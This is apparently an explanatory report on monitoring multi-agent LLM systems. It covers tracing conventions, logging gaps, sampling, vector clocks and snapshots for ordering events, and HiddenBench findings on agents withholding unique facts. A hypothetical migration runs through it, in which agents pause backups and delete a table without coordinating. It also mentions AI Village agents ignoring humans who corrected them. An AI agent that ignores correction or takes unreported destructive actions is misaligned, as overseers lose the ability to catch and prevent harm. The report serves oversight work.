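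Reports conflict on whether these conventions are final, but the names can still change. Shah (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* that the group stabilized them in June 2026. Datadog reported that OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository that month so that the group could revise them without waiting for the main release cycle. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, checked the new repository on August 21 and found that it still marked the conventions as "Development" and had no official release. Shah may have mistaken the move for stabilization.

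Companies are using the conventions anyway. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic started a public beta that exports OpenTelemetry traces from its platform for building agents. But Groves, a Datadog engineer, describes teams that believe they follow version 1.37 of the conventions while their software sends older or nonstandard fields. A converter can translate some of these, and OpenTelemetry's Weaver tool can check what a program emits. *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (OpenTelemetry, 2026) describes a trial in which AI agents write the recording code for new frameworks, check it with Weaver and submit it to engineers for review.

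A wrong field name can mislead an overseer. If a search for restarted backups returns nothing, it may be because nobody restarted any, or because the agent that did used a different field name. OpenTelemetry (2026) warns of a similar ambiguity in an empty dashboard. Before relying on an empty result, the overseer can have each agent perform a harmless test action and check that the search finds all forty actions.

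### What the default settings leave out

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises software makers not to record a model's instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in. It advises this because the text is often large and sensitive, storing it can be expensive or conflict with regulations, and companies may want different people to have access to user data and operational data. Recording a tool call's arguments and results is also optional.

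Suppose the migration agents work through a general-purpose tool called `run_command`. By Wednesday evening, the default settings would have left out everything that matters:

| Agent | Span under the default settings | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Backup agent | `execute_tool run_command`, Monday, no error | The command, which paused the backups |
| Checking agent | `execute_tool run_command`, Wednesday, no error | The result, which listed the missing rows |
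| Cleanup agent | `invoke_agent cleanup`, unfinished | The instruction to delete the old table on Thursday night |

A more specific tool, such as `pause_backups`, would reveal more, because the tool's name is part of the span.

The cleanup agent's span also arrives too late. Programs normally send a span when the operation ends, so the span for a run that lasts until Thursday night reaches the overseer after the deletion. The agent's individual model calls are much shorter, so their spans arrive in time, and they can include the instructions if the company has opted in.

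Opting in fixes the biggest gap, which is that an investigator otherwise can't tell what an agent was acting on. (The section on tracing failures reports how much recorded inputs help.) But even with every option on, the agent and tool spans have no field for some information.

Even a full trace may not record how an agent interpreted its input. In Reid and colleagues' travel example, the trace would contain the chatbot's request and the booking agent's purchase, but it might omit the assumption that led from one to the other. That assumption, that the traveler was an executive leaving from head office, would appear only if the model wrote it down in its reasoning.

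A span also has no field for permissions. It can show that the cleanup agent deleted a table, but not whether the agent was allowed to or which other agents could have done the same. An overseer who wants to check that none of the thirty-seven other agents copied the payments would find it very useful to know which of them had permission to.

Finally, traces miss influence that passes through shared files. A program can attach identifiers to a call, but an ordinary file doesn't carry them. When Claude Sonnet created the empty contact list in the AI Village, the agents that later found it received no call from Sonnet, so their traces would have had no link to the file's origin. The conventions have a field for the data source an agent consults, but it identifies a whole database or document collection, not a file's version or author.

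### What logging systems keep

Published designs for logging agents' activity keep more than OpenTelemetry does by default. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies from 2024 to August 2026 and compared sixteen logging designs in detail. These designs commonly keep each operation's inputs, outputs, timing, cost and context. Fewer record the agent's reasoning or its permissions. Software can capture inputs and outputs as they pass, but somebody has to deliberately expose the reasoning or link a permission to the action it allowed. The survey covers research designs, so it does not establish what companies keep.

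The designs also record what happens inside one agent better than what passes between agents. Wang and colleagues point out that detailed logs from both ends of an exchange are not enough if nothing connects them. This is the more serious gap for an overseer concerned with joint facts.

Some systems try to reconstruct an agent's missing reasoning afterwards. Watson, for example, infers reasoning that could have led from the agent's inputs to its outputs. The result can suggest where to look, but it is another program's inference, and an overseer shouldn't treat it as a record of what the agent assumed.

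Most designs put the recording code inside the agent's own software, which has ready access to the agent's identity and current task. Fewer record activity from outside, as AgentSight does by monitoring an agent's encrypted exchanges with its model and its effects on the operating system. Outside recording can catch actions that the agent's software never reports, but someone then has to match each action to an agent and task. Wang and colleagues found only a few designs that combine both approaches. OpenTelemetry has since released version 1.0.0 of a tool that records running Linux applications without changes to their code, which should make outside recording easier.

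The backup service's log and the backup agent's records would be valuable together in the migration. The service's log is separate, so it would show a pause even if the agent's software failed to record the command. Only the agent's records would show that it paused the backups to speed up the copying and meant to restart them.

### Recording what a trace misses

Reid and colleagues recommend several additions that fill these gaps. The simplest is the structured handoff, in which an agent passes on a task by filling in a form. In the travel example, the form has fields for the departure airport, destination, date and cabin class. The chatbot doesn't have the airport or the class, so it leaves those fields empty. The booking agent then has the chatbot ask the traveler for them, and books the flight only once the form is complete.

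A form could also expose the danger to the payments. If every agent had to enter the share of rows not yet copied and the date of the latest backup before deleting a table, the cleanup agent would have to write "3%" and "Monday" in the same record. Anyone reading it would have most of what they need to see the problem. But somebody has to choose the right fields in advance. A language model may also fill an empty field with a guess, and "head office" looks like a plausible answer to a question about departure. Asking for the source of each value makes such guesses easier to spot.

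When nobody has anticipated which field a log will need, agents can record their interpretations. Reid and colleagues suggest logging both what an agent received and what it inferred from it. The booking agent would record that it assumed a departure from head office, and the cleanup agent might record that it assumed every row had been copied. A monitor could then check these assumptions against other agents' findings, which is a narrower search than comparing entire logs. However, an agent may omit an assumption it does not notice making, and its stated interpretation may not be what drove its decision.

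Every record also needs to identify the agent that acted, and a name or model version isn't enough if many copies are running. OpenTelemetry's example of an agent identifier is the ID of an OpenAI assistant, which can hold many conversations at once. Reid and colleagues call for identifiers that distinguish individual instances and link each one to a named person who is accountable for it. They also advise against shared credentials. If all forty agents log in to the database with one account, the database's log will show that the account deleted the table but not which agent did. Within one company, existing identity systems can prevent this if they are used properly, but identifiers can disappear when a task crosses to another company, as discussed in the section on agents that belong to different organisations.

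For shared files, the remedy is provenance, a record of who created each file and on what evidence. It would have shown the AI Village's agents that Sonnet had made the contact list itself, without a source. In a traced system, the writer can store its trace and span identifiers alongside the file, and an agent that later reads it can link to that span. The overseer can then follow the file's influence from one trace to another. This works only if the record covers reads as well as writes. Version-control software already records who changed a file, but generally not who relied on it. Reid and colleagues do not consider provenance a clean fix, and the AI Village's agents might have ignored it, as they ignored the humans who corrected them.

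These additions differ in what they cost:

| Addition | Storage | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Structured handoffs | A few short fields per handoff | Less room for stray confidential details than in free text, though the fields may still hold personal data |
| Logged interpretations | Up to a paragraph per decision, which the model also has to generate | Puts guesses about people on record, such as a traveler's seniority |
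| Instance identities | One identifier per record | Links an agent's actions to the employee accountable for it |
| Provenance on shared files | One entry per write, and one per read | Shows whose agents read which files |

### The cost of keeping the full text

Full inputs take up far more space than any of these additions, mainly because of repetition. A language model normally receives its whole context again at each call, and the field for input messages holds that whole history. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls and its context grows by 1,000 tokens each time. Recording every input in full takes

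1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 20.1 million tokens,

or about 80 megabytes at four bytes per token. Only 200,000 of those tokens are new text, which takes 0.8 megabytes. For forty such agents, the choice is between 3.2 gigabytes and 32 megabytes. Systems that store each piece of text once, and refer to it afterwards, therefore save about 99% of the space without losing anything.

On these figures, storage is a weak reason for a company not to record its own agents' inputs during a risky job. Even the two billion tokens that the Fermat team wrote would take up only about 8 gigabytes. Storage is a bigger concern for a consumer service with millions of conversations a day, or for a company whose tracing provider charges a lot for large records.

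Privacy is the harder problem. The copying agents handle customers' payments, so a full record of their work would put payment details into a logging system that many engineers can search. For production use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing such text separately under its own access controls and keeping only a reference to it in the span. An overseer often doesn't need the sensitive details. To find the threatened loss, for example, it needs the numbers of the missing rows but not the customers' names. Reid and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in which agents work with placeholders and a trusted program substitutes the real values only at the end, so the agents' logs never contain the customers' data.

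### Sampling can break up the evidence

Companies with a lot of traffic often keep only a random sample of their traces. Google's first production version of Dapper kept about one in 1,024. The reasoning was that any pattern worth noticing on a busy service will happen thousands of times, so a small sample will still include it. That reasoning doesn't hold for a migration that happens once, because a small sample will probably miss it.

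Sampling is even less reliable for facts that take several traces to establish. If a company keeps each trace independently with probability *p*, it keeps all *m* traces needed to establish a fact with probability *p*ᵐ. At 1%, it keeps both of two related traces once in 10,000 cases, and all three traces from the backup, checking and cleanup agents once in a million. If each of the forty agents produces one trace, the company will keep none in about two migrations out of three. To have an even chance of keeping the backup, checking and cleanup traces together, it would need to keep 79% of all traces.

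The sampler can instead use the migration number to make one decision for the whole migration, keeping either all of its traces or none. It then keeps all three traces for 1% of migrations, ten thousand times as often as before, but the company still has no evidence for the other 99%.

Companies can make the sampling decision before or after a task runs. Deciding at the start takes little computing, and the programs can pass the decision along with the trace identifier, so that they all record the task or all skip it. But the sampler can use only what is known at that moment, such as the type of operation and the model, so on Monday it can't distinguish the backup agent's task from routine maintenance.

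Tail sampling, which means deciding after the task which traces to keep, lets the company keep every trace that contains an error or took unusually long. The collector has to hold all the spans until then, which is awkward for agents that work for days. Datadog's May newsletter (2026) explains that OpenTelemetry's tail sampler keeps this information in memory and loses it at every restart, and that any change to the collector's configuration caused a restart. OpenTelemetry had accepted a proposal to restart only the affected parts.

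The main problem is that tail sampling usually evaluates one trace at a time, and more memory would not solve that. The backup agent paused the backups without an error, and the checking agent completed its comparison successfully. A rule that keeps only failed or slow tasks would therefore discard both traces by Wednesday evening, when the payments could still be saved.

An overseer of a job like this should keep a short record of every action, listing the agent, the operation, the object it affected and the time. At 200 bytes per record, forty agents that each take 200 actions produce 1.6 megabytes. If the company must sample the bulky text, it can do so separately from the spans. OpenTelemetry provides for a function that uploads inputs and outputs to separate storage whether or not the sampler keeps the span. The company could save all inputs and outputs this way and decide what to delete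 after confirming that the new database is complete.

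## Putting the records into a consistent order

Suppose the backup agent does restart the backups on Thursday night. If the old table still exists, the backup service immediately copies it, including the 3% of rows that are nowhere else. The cleanup agent deletes the table at about the same time. The payments are lost unless the restart came first. The backup agent's machine logged the restart at 23:00:01.2 and the cleanup agent's machine logged the deletion at 23:00:01.9, so the payments appear to be safe.

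That conclusion depends on two clocks agreeing. If the clock on the backup agent's machine is one second behind, the restart actually happened at 23:00:02.2, after the deletion. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) gives one part in a million as a typical limit on a crystal clock's error. That is almost a tenth of a second per day, so a clock could be a second off after twelve days without synchronization. A log may also show when the agent's software sent a command rather than when the database carried it out.

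Lamport also shows that timestamps never put an effect before its cause if the clocks differ by less than the shortest time in which one event can influence another. A language-model agent usually takes seconds to read a message and act on it, so clocks that agree to within a tenth of a second will put the message before the response. The timestamps can still reverse the order of two actions that agents take independently at almost the same time, as here. They also don't show whether one agent could have known what the other had done.

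### Happened-before and vector clocks

Lamport's alternative does without clock times. It defines a relation, "happened before", written →, by three rules:

- If *a* and *b* are events in the same process and *a* comes first, then *a* → *b*.
- If *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt, then *a* → *b*.
- If *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*, then *a* → *c*.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. No chain of messages can have carried influence between them, though they may have occurred at different times. *a* → *b* means only that *a* could have influenced *b*.

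Vector clocks let a program read this relation directly from the records. Each agent's software keeps a list of counters, one for every agent, which all start at zero. Babaoğlu and Marzullo (1993), in *Consistent Global States of Distributed Systems*, give the rules for updating them:

1. At each event, the software adds one to its own agent's counter.
2. When the agent sends a message, the software attaches the whole list.
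3. When a message arrives, the software raises each of its counters to the value in the message, if that is higher, and then adds one to its own.

Suppose that on Thursday evening, before the restart, the backup agent tells the cleanup agent that no backup job is using the old table. The vectors are then:

| Event | Vector (backup, cleanup) |
|---|---|
| Backup agent pauses the backups | (1, 0) |
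| Backup agent sends its message | (2, 0) |
| Backup agent restarts the backups | (3, 0) |
| Cleanup agent receives the message | (2, 1) |
| Cleanup agent deletes the old table | (2, 2) |

One event happened before another exactly when none of its counters is higher and at least one is lower. The pause, (1, 0), therefore happened before the deletion, (2, 2). The restart, (3, 0), has a higher first counter than the deletion and a lower second one, so the two are concurrent. These records therefore do not show whether the payments survived.

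Lamport's original logical clocks give each event a single number, which would be 3 for the restart and 4 for the deletion. Sorting by that number would put the restart first, even though the messages provide no evidence that it happened first.

### Consistent cuts

An overseer that asks forty agents for their current states will get answers from forty slightly different moments. A cut is a choice of one moment per agent. It is consistent if every message that an agent has received by its chosen moment was sent by the sender's chosen moment. If the overseer's picture shows the cleanup agent after it received the backup agent's message, but shows the backup agent before it sent that message, the cut is inconsistent and the system can never have been in that state.

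Babaoğlu and Marzullo show how this can cause a false alarm. In their example, three servers send each other requests, and each server waits for an answer before continuing. A monitor asks every server which requests it has not yet answered. From the replies, it concludes that server 1 is waiting for server 3, which is waiting for server 2, which is waiting for server 1, so it reports a deadlock. But the servers were never deadlocked. Server 1 sent its request to server 3 after replying to the monitor, and server 3 replied later and included that request. Asking more often would give the monitor more recent replies, but would not guarantee that they were consistent with each other.

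### Taking a snapshot

Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots*, give an algorithm that finds a consistent cut while the system keeps running. It uses a special message called a marker, which has no effect on the work itself:

1. Any process can start. It records its own state and sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else on them.
2. When another process receives its first marker, it records its own state and records the channel that brought the marker as empty. It then sends markers on all its outgoing channels, again before any other message.
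3. On each of its other incoming channels, a process records the messages that arrive after it recorded its state and before that channel's marker. These messages were in transit.
4. A process is finished once a marker has arrived on every incoming channel. The processes then send what they recorded to a collector.

The cut is consistent because any message sent after the sender recorded its state travels behind a marker, so the receiver records its own state before the message arrives. If each of the forty agents can message every other agent, a snapshot takes 40 × 39 = 1,560 markers.

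The algorithm assumes that channels lose nothing and deliver messages in the order sent, and that markers can reach every process from the one that started the snapshot. Mattern describes snapshot algorithms that don't need messages to arrive in order. The algorithm also requires each process to record its state in one indivisible step. *Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases* (2025) points out that this would stop a database from completing any transactions while it recorded its state.

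Even a consistent snapshot may show a state that never occurred. Suppose the backup agent records its state while the backups are paused and then sends a marker. While the marker is in transit, the backup agent restarts the backups, and then the cleanup agent deletes the table. When the marker arrives, the cleanup agent records the table as deleted. The snapshot shows that the backups are paused and the table is deleted, but the two were never true at the same time.

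Chandy and Lamport prove only that the system could have gone from its state when the snapshot began to the recorded state, and from there to its state when the snapshot ended. Their proof reorders the events. Suppose an event that came after its process recorded its state is immediately followed by an event in another process that had not yet recorded its state. No message can link the two events, so swapping them gives another possible history. Repeated swaps move all the events that came before their processes' recordings to the front, and the recorded state is the one the system reaches after those events.

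A consistent snapshot is enough to detect stable properties, which stay true once they become true. If a stable property holds in the snapshot, it still held when the snapshot ended, and if it doesn't, it did not hold when the snapshot began. Deadlock is stable, and detecting it is useful because somebody can then break it. But a stable property may also be a harm that has already happened, such as the loss of a table. To prevent harm, an overseer has to watch conditions that come and go, such as paused backups. Babaoğlu and Marzullo see very little value in snapshots for detecting such conditions, because a snapshot can miss a condition that held and show one that never held.

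### Possibly and definitely

Cooper and Marzullo (1991), in *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates*, handle such conditions by considering every order of events that fits the records. "Possibly *p*" means that *p* holds at some point in at least one of those orders, and "Definitely *p*" means that it holds at some point in each of them.

Let *p* be "the backups are paused and the table is deleted". In the migration, *p* holds at some point only if the deletion comes before the restart, and if it does, the payments are lost. The grid below shows all the consistent states, with the backup agent's progress across the top and the cleanup agent's down the side. S₂₁, for example, is the state after two events at the backup agent and one at the cleanup agent.

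| | Nothing yet | Backups paused | Message sent | Backups restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing yet** | S₀₀ | S₁₀ | S₂₀ | S₃₀ |
| **Message received** | impossible | impossible | S₂₁ | S₃₁ |
| **Table deleted** | impossible | impossible | **S₂₂: *p* holds** | S₃₂ |

Four of the twelve combinations are impossible because the cleanup agent cannot receive a message before the backup agent sends it. Each event moves the system one cell to the right or one cell down. Every route starts S₀₀ → S₁₀ → S₂₀, and there are three ways to continue:

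- S₂₀ → S₃₀ → S₃₁ → S₃₂
- S₂₀ → S₂₁ → S₃₁ → S₃₂
- S₂₀ → S₂₁ → S₂₂ → S₃₂

Only the last route passes through S₂₂, so possibly *p* is true and definitely *p* is false.

One more message between the two agents would be enough to determine whether *p* held. If the backup agent had waited to restart the backups until the cleanup agent reported the deletion, every route would include a state where *p* holds. If the cleanup agent had waited to delete the table until the backup agent reported the restart, no route would include one.

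When *p* is an error, Cooper and Marzullo treat possibly *p* as an almost certain sign of a bug, even if the error did not occur this time. The company should fix the procedure even if it finds that the payments survived, because no message between the agents ensured the safe order, and the next migration could happen in the unsafe one.

Both verdicts describe the past. Cooper and Marzullo also define currently *p*, which a monitor can detect by briefly holding back any process that is about to make *p* false. This keeps *p* true long enough to inspect, but to protect the payments, the overseer would have to hold back the agent that is about to make *p* true. Cooper and Marzullo describe a similar safeguard for a pressure vessel, in which the sensor itself closes a safety valve before reporting to the monitor.

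### The cost of checking every order

Cooper and Marzullo's method searches the grid of consistent states, which has one dimension per agent. If forty agents each took 200 actions and never communicated, there would be 201⁴⁰ states, or about 10⁹². If the condition being checked involved only three of those agents, there would be about eight million, which a computer can search. Agents also need to report only the events that could change the condition. All forty agents' software must still attach vectors to every message, because influence between the three can pass through the other thirty-seven.

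Chase and Garg (1995) prove in *On Techniques and their Limitations for the Global Predicate Detection Problem* that detecting an arbitrary condition is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast on every large case. *On Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Computations* proves that detection is already NP-complete for quite simple conditions of the form "(A or B) and (C or D) and ...", even if each letter concerns a different process.

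Without the "or", the problem becomes easy. To check possibly *p* when *p* is a conjunction, meaning that several agents' local conditions all hold at once, a monitor can work as follows:

1. For each agent, it lists the periods in which that agent's condition held, with the vectors of the events that began and ended them.
2. It takes the earliest period from each list.
3. If one of these periods ended before another began, in the happened-before sense, it can't overlap with that period or any later one in the same list. The monitor discards it and takes the next period from its list.
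4. If no period ended before another began, all the conditions could have held together, and possibly *p* is true. If a list runs out, it is false.

For forty agents with 200 periods each, this takes on the order of 40² × 200 = 320,000 comparisons. The threatened loss of payments is a conjunction of three local conditions (the table is deleted, the new server lacks some rows, and the backups are paused), so it belongs to the easy class. *Detection of strong unstable predicates in distributed programs* (Garg and Waldecker, 1996) gives algorithms for detecting conditions that hold in every order consistent with the records.

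Chase and Garg also found an efficient way to check whether a sum of variables on different processes could have fallen below a limit. If each variable counts how many copies of the payments one service holds, an overseer can use the method to check whether the total could ever have been less than one.

Clocks can narrow the search if the overseer knows how far apart their readings can be. If the two machines' clocks agree to within half a second, the 0.7-second gap proves that the restart came first. *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* defines versions of "possibly" and "definitely" for this case and finds that, under reasonable assumptions, they take less work to detect than the versions based on "happened-before".

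### State and messages in a team of language models

Few researchers have applied these methods to language-model agents, and most of the work dates from 2026. The closest match is *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026), which adds vector clocks to a framework called ZipperGen. In Bollig's example, one agent tests a software patch and another merges it. The testing agent reports a pass, then finds a failure and sends a correction, but the merge happens while the correction is in transit. A log sorted by sending time would wrongly suggest that the merging agent ignored the failure, whereas the vector clocks show that it could not have known about the failure when it merged the patch.

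ZipperGen uses the vectors to control what agents do. It allows the merge only if the latest test result that has reached the merging agent is a pass and concerns the same version of the patch. This rule doesn't prevent the bad merge in the example, because it can use only information that has arrived. Bollig proved in the proof checker Lean that the monitor evaluates such rules correctly. With four agents, the monitor took less than a tenth of a millisecond per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a synthetic test with 32 agents, it added 17 kilobytes. Bollig didn't measure whether the monitor helps an overseer catch failures in a working team.

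To use the theory, an overseer has to decide what counts as an agent's state and what counts as a message. The state includes the agent's context and anything its software keeps outside the context, such as private notes and unfinished tool calls. Messages include handoffs and any file that one agent writes and another reads. *Global Coherence* (2026) treats an authoritative item as read if it entered a model's context and influenced its proposal, even if the model's final tool call doesn't touch the item. Since it is hard to tell which items influenced a model, the safest approach is to record everything that entered its context.

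Snapshots are harder to adapt than vectors. Saving an agent's context is easy, but a shared file has no channel for sending a marker. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) bases its model of agent checkpoints on Chandy and Lamport's work but leaves out messages in transit. It notes that restoring the agents doesn't generally restore the files and services they have changed. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) adds that a consistent snapshot can still contain a plan based on outdated assumptions.

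### Missing links and false ones

Lamport describes a person who enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who enters another request on a different computer. The computers may put the second request first, because they have no record of the call. A shared file can cause the same problem. Suppose the backup agent had written its message to a file, and the agents' logs recorded the write and the read without linking them. The deletion's vector would then be (0, 2) instead of (2, 2), and all twelve cells of the grid would seem possible, including states in which the table is gone before the backups are paused.

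A missing link can only add possible orders, so it can lead the overseer to conclude wrongly that *p* possibly held, or to miss that *p* definitely held. A finding that *p* was impossible, or that it definitely held, remains valid despite the missing link, provided the logs contain every event that could change *p*. An unlogged restart, for instance, could make the overseer report a loss that never happened.

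False links are more dangerous because they remove orders that were possible. Tarafdar and Garg (1997), in *Addressing False Causality while Detecting Predicates in Distributed Programs*, study processes that run several independent threads of work. An agent that makes two tool calls in parallel is such a process. Suppose the backup agent launches the restart and messages the cleanup agent at the same time, and its log happens to list the restart first. The vectors then imply that the restart happened before the deletion, and the overseer concludes that the payments are safe. But the cleanup agent could have received the message and deleted the table while the restart was still in progress. Logging the start and end of each tool call separately avoids this mistake, but Tarafdar and Garg show that with independent threads, detection is NP-complete in general, even for conjunctions.

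The migration grid is missing a link between the restart and the deletion. They appear concurrent because no message between the agents orders them, but both act on the old table, and their order determines whether the payments survive. Chandy and Lamport's proof assumes that swapping such events is harmless. Treating the database as a third process, and every command to it as a message, fixes this because the database's log then shows whether the copying or the deletion came first.

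### Acting on old information

An agent can also act on information that has changed since the agent read it. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives the example of an agent that reads a travel date of June 14 and spends several seconds drafting a booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to June 21 through another agent, and the first agent books the old date. To detect this, an overseer needs to know which version of the date the agent read, as well as when it made the booking.

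In tests with GPT-4o, Khan found this error in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three kinds of task. Khan designed the tasks behind the highest and lowest figures to produce extreme results, so these rates don't show how common the error is in practice. A system can prevent the error by checking, just before an agent's change takes effect, that nothing the agent read has changed. This check used about 8% more tokens on one task. Locking the data while an agent worked cost up to 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o, and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

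*Global Coherence* explains that if every proposal records what the agent read, and the system checks that record and writes in one indivisible step, the result is the same as if the agents had taken turns. This would not protect the payments, because the cleanup agent never read the list of missing rows, and checking what it did read would not reveal them. It read that no backup job was using the table. That is still true when the deletion is dangerous, and stops being true once the restart makes the deletion safe.

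### When an agent's context is shortened

When a context gets too long, software for long-running agents often replaces the older part with a summary. Suppose the checking agent warns the cleanup agent on Wednesday that the old table holds the only copy of some payments. On Thursday afternoon, the software summarizes the cleanup agent's context and leaves out the warning, and that night the agent deletes the table. The vectors correctly show that the warning happened before the deletion, but an overseer would be wrong to infer that the warning was still in the agent's context when it deleted the table.

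Halpern and Moses's definition of a view can include everything an agent has ever received, and an agent with a shortened context no longer has all of that. The overseer should therefore log each shortening as a separate event, with the text before and after, and check whether the warning is still there. It should also combine the agents' logs rather than their current contexts, because by Thursday the backup agent's context might no longer mention Monday's pause, which its log would still record. Information that an agent must not lose can also be kept outside its context. In Bollig's system, the monitor stores the latest test result separately and checks it before every merge.

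## Asking the agents what they know and checking the answers

The cleanup agent's log shows when it will delete the old table, but it may not show whether the agent assumes that a backup exists. The overseer can ask, because an agent can often state plans and assumptions that nobody recorded. But in experiments with both people and language models, group members tend not to mention facts that only they have. Some answers will also be false.

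### Hidden profiles in human groups

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups to choose a candidate in a simulated political caucus. Each member first read a partial description of the candidates that made the best one look worse than it was. Together, the members had enough information to correct this, but the groups chose whichever candidate had the most supporters before the discussion. Members' recall afterwards suggested that discussion had preserved their distorted views of the candidates. Psychologists call a task a hidden profile when the facts everyone has favor a wrong answer and the right answer requires facts that only one member has.

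Arithmetic accounts for part of the problem. Suppose each member independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact it knows. In a group of four, a fact that everyone knows comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, while a fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time. If the right answer needs four facts, each known to a different member, the chance that all four come up is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. In a group of forty, a fact that everyone knows is almost certain to come up, but a fact that only one member knows still has a 30% chance.

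Later research found the same bias. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod. Groups in that analysis discussed far more common than unique information, and they found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had the full information. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Only the amount of unique information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. An overseer with time for a few questions should therefore ask each agent what it knows that the others don't.

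People may still make the wrong decision after hearing all the facts. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave participants individual information about a hiring decision and then the record of a discussion in which a group had exchanged everything. They still hardly ever solved the hidden profile. As the title suggests, people judge new facts in light of the preference they already have. A human overseer who thinks the migration is going well could read about the pause, the missing rows and the deletion, and still let the deletion go ahead.

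### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of hidden profiles for language models. In one task, four agents decide where to evacuate a village. They all know that West City has well-stocked hotels and is across a bridge, that East Town offers shelter and is through a tunnel, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. The bridge is about to flood and the tunnel is blocked, so the villagers should drive to North Hill. Each danger is a joint fact, because establishing it takes information from two agents.

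HiddenBench has 65 tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more, of which they kept 57. They kept a generated task only if, before any discussion, GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

Across 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after a discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. According to *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), each task offers three options, so random guessing would have scored about 33%. The shared facts are misleading, so agents scored only between 8% and 22% before the discussion, and most models improved after it. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, compared with 98.1%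 when it had all the facts. GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. Neither a model's size nor its score with full information reliably predicted how well its groups did.

Li and colleagues also gave their three handwritten tasks to 24 groups of four people. The people scored 38.5% after discussion and 60.4% when given all the facts, while GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% and 73.3%. The people were worse at reasoning from complete information but better at pooling what each member knew, though 24 groups are too few for a precise comparison.

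Larger groups generally did worse. Li and colleagues tested this only with GPT-4.1:

| Agents | Tasks | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 16.7% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 58 | 7.2% | 32.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 11.6% | 18.0% |
| 6 | 5 | 8.7% | 28.3% |
| 7 | 5 | 1.7% | 2.3% |

The decline is uneven, and three of the rows are based on five tasks each. The tasks also differ from row to row, because Li and colleagues told the task generator to give every agent one necessary fact. A group of seven therefore has to share seven facts, while a group of three has to share three. In real teams, the number of necessary facts doesn't have to grow with the size of the team. The danger to the payments, for example, depends on three agents' facts whether the team has three members or forty.

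The instructions also limited each message to one or two sentences, which probably made omissions more likely. Agents in working systems often write much longer reports.

Li and colleagues did not test any Claude models, or any model as recent as Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models may do better, but the gap had not disappeared by 2026. Babu and colleagues ran HiddenBench with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model. Its groups scored 43.1% when agents spoke in a fixed order, compared with 95.4% for agents that had all the facts. Anthropic also found a large gap in its 2026 experiments with facts split among agents.

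### Where the groups go wrong

A group could fail because its agents don't mention the decisive facts, or because they hear them and reason badly. To find out which, Li and colleagues ran 18 of the tasks with several changes to the discussion:

- With a secretary, an extra agent summarizes in every round what the others have disclosed.
- With forced disclosure, software adds everything an agent was given to its first message.
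- In a structured exchange, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option may be wrong. It then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before it votes.

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% | Not tested |
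| Structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% | Not tested |

Forced disclosure nearly eliminated the failures, so these models can combine the facts once they have them. They fail mainly because agents don't bring the facts out in discussion. The improvements may be smaller on other tasks, because ordinary discussion went unusually badly on these 18. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the whole benchmark but only 17.3% on these tasks.

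Simpler remedies helped GPT-4.1 less on the three handwritten tasks. Its score peaked at 23.3% with 15 rounds of discussion and fell to 13.3% with 20. Telling the agents that their information differed raised it to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, still well below the 73.3% for agents with all the facts. Instructing one agent in four to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's score to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. An overseer should therefore test a devil's advocate on the model in use before relying on it.

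These results suggest a weakness in any monitor that summarizes only the agents' messages. If the backup agent never mentions the pause, even an accurate summary will omit it. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues tested a secretary that assists the agents rather than one that informs an overseer. The secretary helped Gemini 2.5 Flash a great deal, but its summaries went back to the agents, who could respond with facts they had not yet mentioned. Agents would not get that prompt from a monitor that reports only to an overseer.

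The difference between telling agents to share everything and having software share it for them also matters for an overseer. If the relevant contexts are short enough to read together, copying them is more reliable than asking the agents what they contain. Asking the agents is useful when the contexts are too long to combine, or when the overseer wants information the agents have not written down.

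### Choosing the next question

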